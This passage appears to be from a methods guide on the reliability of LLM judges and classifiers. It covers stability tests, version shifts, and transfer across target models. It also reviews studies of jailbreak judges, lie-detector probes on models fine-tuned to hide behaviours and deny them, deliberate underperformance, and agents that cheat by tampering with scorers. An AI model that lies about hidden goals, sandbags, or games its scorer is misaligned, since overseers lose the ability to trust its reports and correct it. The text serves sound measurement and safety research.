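The same transcripts appear in every comparison, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores transcripts that changed in both comparisons or in neither. It counts those that changed only in the later comparison, b, and those that changed only in the same-day comparison, c. If the later run is no less stable, b and c should be about equal, and the exact two-sided p-value is

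p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c, with a maximum of 1.

| Run | Labels that differ from the first run | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 8 (4%) | | | |
| Next day | 9 (4.5%) | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| After the update | 22 (11%) | 16 | 2 | 0.001 |

The next-day rise could easily be noise. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +3 percentage points, so a small change is still possible. The rise after the update is seven points, with an interval of 3 to 11, and is very unlikely to be chance. The overlap between comparisons affects the p-value, but even if none of the eight same-day changes had recurred after the update, p would be 0.016.

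A flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. If 18 of the 22 changed labels went from no to yes and four went from yes to no, the classifier now flags 14 more transcripts, an increase of seven percentage points. McNemar's test on those two counts gives p = 0.004. If 11 labels had changed in each direction, the flagged rate would be the same, although 11% of all labels would be different. Such changes would matter little for a published rate, but a lot for a service that acts on individual labels.

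The team can use the human reference labels to check whether the update helped. If 15 of the 22 changed labels now match the reference and seven no longer do, accuracy has risen by four points. This could be chance (p = 0.13), so the team can be confident that the classifier has changed but not that it has improved.

A set of 200 is about the right size for a shift this large. Detecting a shift of δ in the flagged rate takes roughly

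n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

transcripts for an 80% chance of success, where d is the share of labels that change. With d = 0.11 and δ = 0.07, n is about 175. A three-point shift with 7% of labels changing would take about 600.

### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

A team that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by 12 fixes this, and the update in the invented case would still pass. The problem is worse for products with continuous monitoring, which may run a test after every new item.

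*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that in simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot replies where nothing changed, a standard test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of streams. Li's alternative mixes anchors, which are fixed items already labelled by humans, into the stream. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals, and the monitor tracks the gap between that score and the human label. A change in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed.

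The monitor works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g),

where g is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, q₀ is its average at the start, and λ is a bet chosen before seeing the new score. A second bet with the sign reversed covers shifts in the other direction. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the team looks. Li tracked five quality scores in two directions with an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, so the alarm went off when any stake reached 100.

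To imitate an unannounced update, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through the stream. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. On a second dataset of text summaries, the monitor with 200 anchors detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. The shifts were fairly subtle, raising average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

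A stricter judge is harder to diagnose because it makes the product look worse. When Li told the same judge to score more strictly, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot replies and to the product in the other ten. The anchors have to be frequent enough to reveal the judge's change before the falling scores trigger an alarm about the product.

### Does waiting a day make a difference?

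In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to test whether a language model could predict from a partial solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They preregistered the study, fixing their methods and pass marks in advance, and required the model to pass repeatability tests first. It failed in two separate campaigns, so the main study never took place.

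In the first campaign, the model estimated the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. The median change in these probabilities on a repeat run was only 0.007. But the pass mark required the rankings of the four solutions to have a median correlation of at least 0.90 between runs. The median was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups fell below 0.90.

Both results can be true because many solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The smallest gap between neighbouring solutions in a group had a median of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, far smaller than the random variation between runs.

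In the second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang repeated 100 requests, byte for byte, at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to match exactly, but only 78% did. All the information the provider returned about the model was the same on both days.

They first described this as overnight drift. To test that explanation, they ran the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Before collecting the data, they decided that a difference in agreement below 0.03 would count as no day-to-day effect. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days. A second round over five more days gave 0.815 for the same day and 0.810 for different days. Waiting overnight added almost nothing to the variation within a day.

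In the second round, however, agreement within a single day varied from 0.78 on the worst day to 0.825 on the best, and the researchers could not have predicted the worst day from anything they recorded. A baseline from one day may therefore be slightly too high or too low, so it is better to measure it on two or three days.

#### Other providers and a private server

Zhu and Zhang repeated the test with models from four providers, using 1,000 calls for each.

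| Provider | Same-day agreement | Same-day minus next-day agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.879 | 0.000 |
| OpenAI | 0.850 | 0.000 |
| Qwen | 0.775 | −0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.740 | 0.000 |

Some providers return a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that produced a response. Fingerprints were little help in predicting stability. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day's test, and runs with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (0.854) than runs with different ones (0.884). DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same, so a constant fingerprint can't replace a retest.

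The researchers also ran an open-weight model on their own server, using software designed to stop other requests from affecting the result. Agreement was 0.987 when the server was quiet and 0.893 with eight other streams of requests running. This test covered one model on one type of server, so it doesn't prove that load causes the variation at commercial providers. Still, a retest should run under the load expected in use, because a classifier can look more stable on a quiet server than it will be in practice.

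#### What the ranking task exaggerates

Reversing any one neighbouring pair in a ranking of ten solutions makes the whole ranking count as different, so an agreement of 0.80 doesn't mean that a yes/no classifier would change 20% of its labels. In the original next-day test, half of the 22 changed rankings differed by exactly one such swap. The top choice was the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of all pairs (45 per ranking) kept their order.

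The 99% requirement was also unattainable from the start, since the model couldn't meet it even within one afternoon. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have shown this. They made 52,988 request attempts in the two campaigns, but the main results come from 31 groups and 100 repeated requests, so the total is a poor guide to how precise those results are.

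Comparing same-day and next-day runs is more useful than looking at either figure alone, because the ranking task exaggerates both equally. But the comparison covers only seven days on a dated model snapshot, so it can't show what happens over several months or when a provider releases a new version.

### New versions can be stricter, more lenient or useless

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, using research proposals in machine learning. They used downloadable models, so they could be sure that only the weights changed. For each of three model families, the old and new versions scored both 48 anchors, some of which were chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and a larger pool of proposals chosen without regard to defects. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

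| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on larger pool | Proposals replaced in the top 30% | Replacements beyond same-version noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's shift on the larger pool could be chance, but Qwen clearly became more lenient on both sets, so newer judges are not always stricter. Three pairs of models are too few to show which direction is more common.

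Gemma's average shift was small, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to the new scores can't correct both shifts.

Mistral's new version gave the same score to 93% of the proposals in the larger pool. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so a spot check of the rationales would have found nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so the failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the model did not have this problem when scoring code reviews.

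Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. The checks run in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still distinguish good from bad? | More than half of the scores have the same value, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 SD | Don't use it |
| Has the ranking changed? | The versions' rank correlation with each other is lower than either version's with itself | Rescore the old items or keep the old version |
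| Has only the general level changed? | More than 10% of items cross the cutoff | Recalibrate using the anchors |

They chose these thresholds after seeing much of the data, so two later pairs of commercial models provide the more informative test. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the audit found that the new judge was stricter but could still tell good proposals from bad, and recommended recalibration. It identified the right kind of problem but greatly underestimated its size, since 12.5% of proposals crossed the cutoff on the anchors, compared with 33% in the larger pool. Recalibration reduced the latter figure to 19%. On the other pair, two DeepSeek models of different tiers, the new judge was more lenient.

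The audit needs a slight change for a yes/no classifier, where the equivalent of Mistral's collapse would be a jump in the share of items flagged, or sensitivity and specificity that add up to little more than 1. In the second case, the classifier flags items with and without the behaviour almost equally often.

### Five version changes in essay scoring

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similar shifts in a preregistered audit of essay scoring. Twelve LLM judges, including five pairs of older and newer models, each scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The last column gives a 90% interval for the change in weighted kappa between the judge and human scores.

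| Version change | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain. Some scores rose and others fell, even between successive versions of Claude Sonnet. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays would remove this false decline to within about 13 points.

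Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", a change in severity while agreement with human scores stays the same. The data refuted this, since weighted kappa also changed in four of the five pairs. The result for the Llama models was inconclusive. But the choice of agreement measure matters. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score fell by 133 points, yet a team that tracked only the correlation with human scores would have thought the judge had improved slightly, because the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.53.

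Small anchor sets were enough to detect most of these shifts. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. Yes/no labels carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so a behavioural classifier usually needs more items.

The audit also included 12 fixed essays that every judge was meant to score at the start, at a day boundary and at the end of data collection. None of the judges compared showed a shift in behaviour, although a small one could go undetected with only 12 essays. The checks also revealed that the provider had withdrawn Sonnet 4 from accounts like Sunkavalli's partway through the study, when all 12 requests to it failed. The Portuguese scores were already complete, but the English part of the study had to go ahead without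 that judge.

### When a new release makes no measurable difference

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested how accurately four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, chose the better of two answers. They compared each release with the next on three datasets, using McNemar's test on the items that both versions had answered in a readable form. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. The same test did detect a difference between the two smallest Qwen3 models on one dataset, where accuracy was 46% for the smallest and 62% for the next size up.

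This is compatible with the large shifts in the other two studies. A judge that becomes more lenient towards every answer will still prefer the same one of two answers, so pairwise comparisons hide changes in severity. When a classifier labels single replies, the same changes can alter its labels.

Two classifiers can also be equally accurate but assign different labels. If each is wrong on 20% of items, two yes/no classifiers could disagree on anywhere from none to 40% of them. Yang and colleagues tested whether one version made more errors than the other, which is the right test for choosing a judge. A team tracking monthly figures also needs to know how many labels changed and in which direction.

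### Telling drift from an ordinary update

The studies use "drift" to mean different things. Sunkavalli's refuted hypothesis was about severity changing while agreement did not, so its refutation isn't evidence that providers never change a model unannounced. Zhu and Zhang came closer to testing for unannounced changes and found no day-to-day effect beyond the usual noise. But they used dated snapshots over a few days, conditions under which a change was least likely. Neither study rules out a silent update to a model alias several months later.

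The evidence that new versions matter is stronger. Sunkavalli's judges all ran on one commercial platform, so changes to its servers could have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang fixed each version's weights and still found large shifts between versions, so new weights are enough to cause them.

A small next-day difference on a pinned snapshot is therefore most likely noise, and rerunning the frozen transcripts on the same day will usually confirm it. A new version needs a fresh comparison with human labels, even if the provider calls the update minor. Until that is done, the team should report results from the two versions as separate series, because a line joining them could show a trend that comes entirely from the classifier.

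## Testing transfer to other AI models

An unchanged classifier can become less accurate when a team uses it on a different target model. The team developed its prompt, examples and threshold using the first model's replies, and the new model may write differently. If the classifier's error rates differ between the two models, the model that shows the behaviour less often can have the higher measured rate.

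### Why the errors differ

The simplest reason a classifier performs differently across models is that the models refuse in different styles. A keyword rule like the one Quan and colleagues tested will do better on a model that uses a stock apology than on one that answers a safer question without saying so.

LLM judges don't depend on fixed phrases, but the style of a reply still affects them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies to harmful requests in other styles. Human raters had labelled half of the original replies harmful. A human annotator who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with at least 99% of them. Four safety judges, models fine-tuned to recognise harmful content, labelled the original and rewritten replies. Their labels changed most when the replies were rewritten as stories.

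| Judge | Harmful replies missed: original | As stories | Harmless replies flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from 50 replies, so a single reply changes it by two points. Three of the judges flagged fewer stories of both kinds, as they would with higher thresholds, while Llama Guard flagged more. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55% of the original replies and 39% of the stories. A model that often answers in narrative form would therefore look safer than one that gives the same information in plain prose.

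Length can have a similar effect. When Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage after each reply, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate doubled to 24%. Visible reasoning also matters, because a judge that reads it has much more evidence about models that write out their reasoning before they answer than about models that don't.

A judge may also be biased towards models from its own developer, which is one possible reason Gemini and the Claude judges disagreed in Ayyagari's tests. Human labels and a judge from another developer can help test for this. Suppose raters find flattery in 10% of the replies from each of two models, X and Y. A judge from X's developer flags 8% of X's replies and 13% of Y's, a gap of five points that the raters didn't find. Some of that gap may exist because Y's replies are easier to mistake for flattery. If a judge from a third developer flags 9% and 12%,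 three of the five points probably come from the replies, and the other two could come from the first judge's bias towards its own developer's models.

Human raters can also be less reliable on a new model, as the VERA-MH results suggested. A team should therefore measure rater agreement separately for each target model before blaming the classifier.

### Leaving one model out

To estimate how a classifier will do on a model it has never seen, a team can set aside one of the models it already has:

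1. Raters label a random sample of replies from each target model, without knowing which model wrote them.
2. The team sets one model aside and uses only the others to write the prompt, train the classifier and choose the threshold.
3. It measures sensitivity and specificity on the model it set aside, with the threshold fixed.
4. It refits the threshold on half of that model's labelled replies and measures again on the other half.
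5. It repeats the process until every model has had its turn.

Models from one developer often write alike, so holding out a whole model family is a stricter test than holding out one model from it. Step 2 needs particular care with an LLM judge, because if the person editing the judge's prompt has read transcripts from all the models, none of them is truly held out.

Here are invented results for the detector of delusion-affirming replies. The threshold chosen on the other three models happened to be 7 every time.

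| Model held out | Sensitivity and specificity, threshold fixed at 7 | Refitted threshold | Sensitivity and specificity after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.95 | 7 | 0.90 and 0.95 |
| B | 0.87 and 0.94 | 7 | 0.87 and 0.94 |
| C | 0.60 and 0.99 | 5 | 0.88 and 0.95 |
| D | 0.65 and 0.80 | 6 | 0.74 and 0.73 |

The detector ranks model C's replies well but gives them lower scores, perhaps because C is terse, and lowering the threshold corrects most of the resulting errors. Refitting the threshold hardly helps with model D because the detector ranks D's replies poorly, so the team has to change the prompt or the judge.

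If each of these models affirmed a delusion in 2% of its replies, the fixed threshold would flag 6.7% of A's replies, 2.2% of C's and 20.9% of D's. A ranking based on these figures would show D affirming delusions almost ten times as often as C, even though their true rates are the same. Averaging the error rates over the four models would hide this, so the report should give them for each model.

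The fixed-threshold result is the better guide to the next release, because nobody will have labelled any of its replies. But four models are too few for a firm prediction. If the results on K models have mean m and standard deviation s, and the next model is a random draw from the same population, a 95% prediction interval for it is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The balanced accuracies at the fixed threshold are 0.925, 0.905, 0.795 and 0.725, so m is 0.84, s is 0.094 and t is 3.18. The interval runs from 0.50, which is chance, to beyond 1. With ten models and the same spread, the lower end would be 0.61. Labelling more replies from the same four models would barely narrow it.

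Comparing two models takes more replies. With 50 true cases from each model and a sensitivity near 0.90, the difference between the two sensitivities is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

### An audit of four safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) audited how well safety judges work when researchers are trying to break a model's safeguards. It compared their verdicts with 6,642 human labels and concluded that the judges were on average little better than a coin toss.

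The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from the HarmBench benchmark and put them to four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They sent some requests as written and altered others with four automated methods for getting past refusals. Some of these methods make many attempts or use a safety judge's score as a guide.

People scored the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any score of 3 or more counted as harmful. A reply that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its information was wrong. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid labellers to do the other 4,272. When they rechecked 90 of these assignments, they agreed on 95%, though with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

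Four fine-tuned judges from 2024 (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) then labelled the replies. To calculate accuracy, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and kind of prompt, which left 2,746 replies. The average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption.

Accuracy depended on the combination of target model and prompt type. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Each combination averaged about 137 replies, so both figures are uncertain by roughly eight points either way. Replies to unaltered requests were among the hardest to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so a correction worked out on one model wouldn't have suited the other. Across all prompts, replies from the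 two smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's replies was only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the kind of prompt. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem either, because the judges often made the same mistakes. Judges with overall accuracies of 0.51 to 0.59 were right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the others had got wrong. That comparison holds out one judge at a time, so it doesn't show how a judge would do on a target model left out of its development.

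#### How hard the replies were

The "coin toss" result depends heavily on which replies people labelled. The researchers ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, on all the replies, then sent only the ones it flagged to the human labellers. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so this filtering saved much work, but it also removed nearly all the replies that any judge would get right.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of replies it is tested on, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 replies include 800 plain refusals, 100 harmful answers and 100 harmless answers that look like compliance. A judge is right on 99% of the refusals, 80% of the harmful answers and 30% of the lookalikes, so it labels 90% of all replies correctly and has a balanced accuracy of 0.86. A second judge flags most of the harmful answers and lookalikes but none of the refusals. If the first judge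 is tested on a sample of those flagged replies with equal numbers of harmful answers and lookalikes, its accuracy is (80% + 30%)/2 = 55%.

The 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues, which tested two of the same judges as the audit, also suggests this. On its 100 original replies, which were balanced but not filtered by another judge, the HarmBench classifier was right on 83% and Llama Guard 3 on 92%. Filtering may not explain the whole gap, because the target models and prompts also differed. Definitions of harm may also contribute, because each judge was trained on a different one and the audit's human labellers used another.

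The audit therefore shows that these judges add very little once StrongREJECT has flagged a reply, but not that they are near chance on all the replies such a test produces. Filtering also weakens the comparison between target models. If StrongREJECT makes different mistakes on Llama and Gemma, the replies that reached the human labellers differed in how hard they were to judge, and balancing the classes doesn't fix that.

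#### Counts that don't add up

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes the labelled set as "relatively balanced", with 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). But 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total, so either the percentages or the class names are swapped. The paper also gives the total once as 6,442, probably a typo, because the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.

The 22% figure probably refers to harmful replies, since the paper also reports fewer replies at each step up the harm scale. StrongREJECT's precision would then be 22%, and nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong. If 22% is instead the share of harmless replies, its precision would be 78%. The balanced set would be the same size either way, so it can't show which reading is correct. Anyone who wants to reuse the precision figure would need to recount the classes in the released data.

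#### What happens to reported success rates

Researchers usually count an attempt to break a model's safeguards as successful if a judge flags any of the replies, so the chance of a false success grows with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 and the errors are independent, a model that never complies has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 tries. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 tries per request, which would make a false flag almost certain at that error rate.

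To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each reported success rate by the judge's precision. On one target model, the method that makes the most attempts went from the highest success rate to the lowest. The order of the other methods could also depend on judge errors, so a method reported as more effective may only produce more false alarms from the judge.

Filtering distorts this result much less than it distorts the accuracy figures, because a reported success rate counts only flagged replies. Nobody labelled the unflagged replies, though, so the correction removes replies that StrongREJECT wrongly flagged but doesn't add harmful ones it missed.

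The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting it as a success. If precision is 22% and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. Replies to the same request tend to share errors, so the true chance is lower and it is safer to have a person read the flagged replies.

The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70%. They chose those requests because the judges had done well on them, so some of the improvement is luck and would disappear on new replies.

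### Reusing a probe or reusing its recipe

For an LLM judge, "the same classifier" means the same model and prompt, but for a probe the phrase is ambiguous. A trained probe is a set of weights for one model's activations. Another model usually has a different number of activations, so the probe can't run on it. Even when the numbers match, the same position can carry different information, which makes the probe's scores meaningless.

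A team can reuse the training data, the method for choosing a layer and the procedure for setting the threshold to train a new probe on the new model. If the new model is a fine-tuned version of the original, the old probe will still run, and the team can test transfer directly by measuring that probe's errors on the fine-tuned model.

Cooney and colleagues retrained their lie detectors for every target model, including each fine-tuned one, so their results show how well the training methods transfer. A team that kept using its old probe after a model update could easily do worse.

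### Lie detectors on 31 models

The June 2026 study covers 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The researchers asked each model trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through means such as pressure, a role or a direct instruction. They kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the answer. This gave about 5,000 test items, and they tuned the detectors on another 3,000 with different questions and prompts.

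They compared four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the target model's reasoning and answer, but not the hidden instruction to lie.
- **Goldowsky-Dill probe:** a probe trained on true and false statements, which averages its score over the tokens of the answer.
- **Did-you-lie probe:** the researchers' own design, which reads the activations when the model answers whether it lied.
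- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that asks 50 yes/no questions on other subjects after the possible lie, and uses how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

All four classifiers did better on more capable models. The rank correlations between their performance and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But results for individual models varied widely around that trend, as these balanced accuracies show.

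| Target model | Reasoning judge | Goldowsky-Dill probe | Did-you-lie probe | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The reasoning judge was the best detector on most models and the worst on Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Those two don't write out their reasoning, and neither do two older Gemma models on which the judge scored 0.52 and 0.59. Without the reasoning, the judge can tell that an answer is false but has little evidence that the model knew it was false. Its fixed threshold of 8 out of 10 may have hurt its performance further, since a careful judge would rarely be that sure. The missing reasoning probably also strengthens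 the correlation between the judge's performance and model capability, because the models without it are among the least capable in the study.

A change in how a probe is trained can improve its accuracy on one model and reduce it on another. Training the Goldowsky-Dill probe on more varied examples of deception raised its balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B, a closely related model. The median across all the models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

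Evidence used for the reference labels may not transfer either. Some studies treat a model's own confession as a sign that it has a hidden behaviour. Researchers asked three ordinary models 160 questions about four such behaviours, none of which the models had learned. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 31 times, Qwen 3.6 27B four times and Qwen 3.5 27B once.

### Models trained to lie

A model that lies because its prompt tells it to may differ from one that learned to lie in training. To study the second kind, the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to each have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. The seven behaviours included inventing citations, self-promotion and deliberately failing maths questions in English. The researchers trained six of them into both Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They trained the seventh only into Qwen 3.6 27B, because the older model didn't lie consistently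 enough.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions describing it and generated about 2,000 questions. The base model answered these with the instructions in place, and GPT-5.5 made small edits to the answers. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers. One trained model believes that every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it used feminine endings and explained why in its reasoning. When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then denied it.

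A denial is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so the researchers discarded any run in which the belief didn't appear in the model's reasoning. They also tested whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike the training data. On these tasks, the gender models used their beliefs in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of cases.

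The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. All the figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

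The paper attributes the figures for prompted lies to the same models, but its results for the two Qwen base models are different. On those models, the did-you-lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88, and the unrelated questions scored 0.76 and 0.80. There is a clear drop whichever figures are used, but its exact size is uncertain.

Part of the drop is a threshold problem. The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, yet one has a balanced accuracy of 0.52 and the other 0.65. If the scores for lies and honest answers are roughly normal with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could give is

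Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 0.68 for both probes and 0.59 for the unrelated questions. Refitting the threshold would rescue some of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's performance, but all three detectors would still make far too many errors to support a confident claim about any one answer.

The choice of threshold also explains why the detection rate in the original Goldowsky-Dill result was corrected from 96% to 73.2%. The method scores an answer by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The released code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all the answers. Anyone who applies the method to a new model should check what share of ordinary answers the new probe actually flags.

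The trained models differ from the prompted ones in both what they lie about and where the lie comes from. To separate these effects, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instructions as a prompt. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions again scored at chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained models. This test covered only the gender secret.

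The reasoning judge did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers kept only runs in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning, which they acknowledge favours a judge that reads the reasoning. The 0.82 is therefore a fair estimate only for models that reason openly about what they are hiding. All 13 models also come from two closely related Qwen models, so the results are weak evidence about other model families.

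### What a probe picks up from its training data

Probes can fail on new data even when the target model stays the same. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive roleplay by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets from the same model. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had engaged in insider trading, 0.706 on the model's reports about the trading, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

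The activations contained the information needed to recognise deception, since probes trained directly on each dataset reached between 0.869 and 0.950. To find out why the roleplay probe performed worse, the researchers broke the activations down into 100 principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and searched for the components that worked best on each new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, a probe trained only on roleplay came close to one trained on the new data. This shows what is possible, but a team without labels for the new datasets could not use the method, because the search relied on them.

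The components that the original probe relied on most did not transfer. They seemed to encode surface features of the roleplay scenarios, while those that did transfer seemed to encode the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. A language model read examples of each component and picked out 19 that looked general. Restricting the probe to those 19 raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

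Yoo and Skapars studied one model and one layer, and they didn't test whether removing a component changes the model's behaviour, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It would also account for some failures across models. If a probe learns the style of its training dataset on one model, a probe trained the same way on the next model will probably learn it too, and retraining won't help unless the training data are more varied.

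### Ranking models by how often they cheat

Published rankings depend on error rates being similar across models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a ranking of 20 models by how often they cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and each variant of a scenario runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

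GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest score on the tracker, at 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol has 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The tracker's front page gives no overall or per-model error rates for the method that labels runs as cheating. Anyone relying on the ranking should check the methodology for these rates and ask for them if they aren't there.

Those error rates matter more when the gap between models' scores is small. Suppose all four models really cheated in 0.8% of runs and the detector caught every case. To produce the published scores, the detector would have to raise false alarms on 0.3% of Sol's honest runs, about 7% of Neon's and more than 62% of Flash's. Labelling errors could easily explain the order of Astra and Sol and could in principle explain Neon's score, but they can't plausibly explain Flash's.

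Missed cases could also distort the ranking. If the detector caught only one in ten of Astra's cheats but all of Neon's, both models could have a true cheating rate of 8%. This is a reason to check sensitivity on the models with the best scores, since a more capable agent may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

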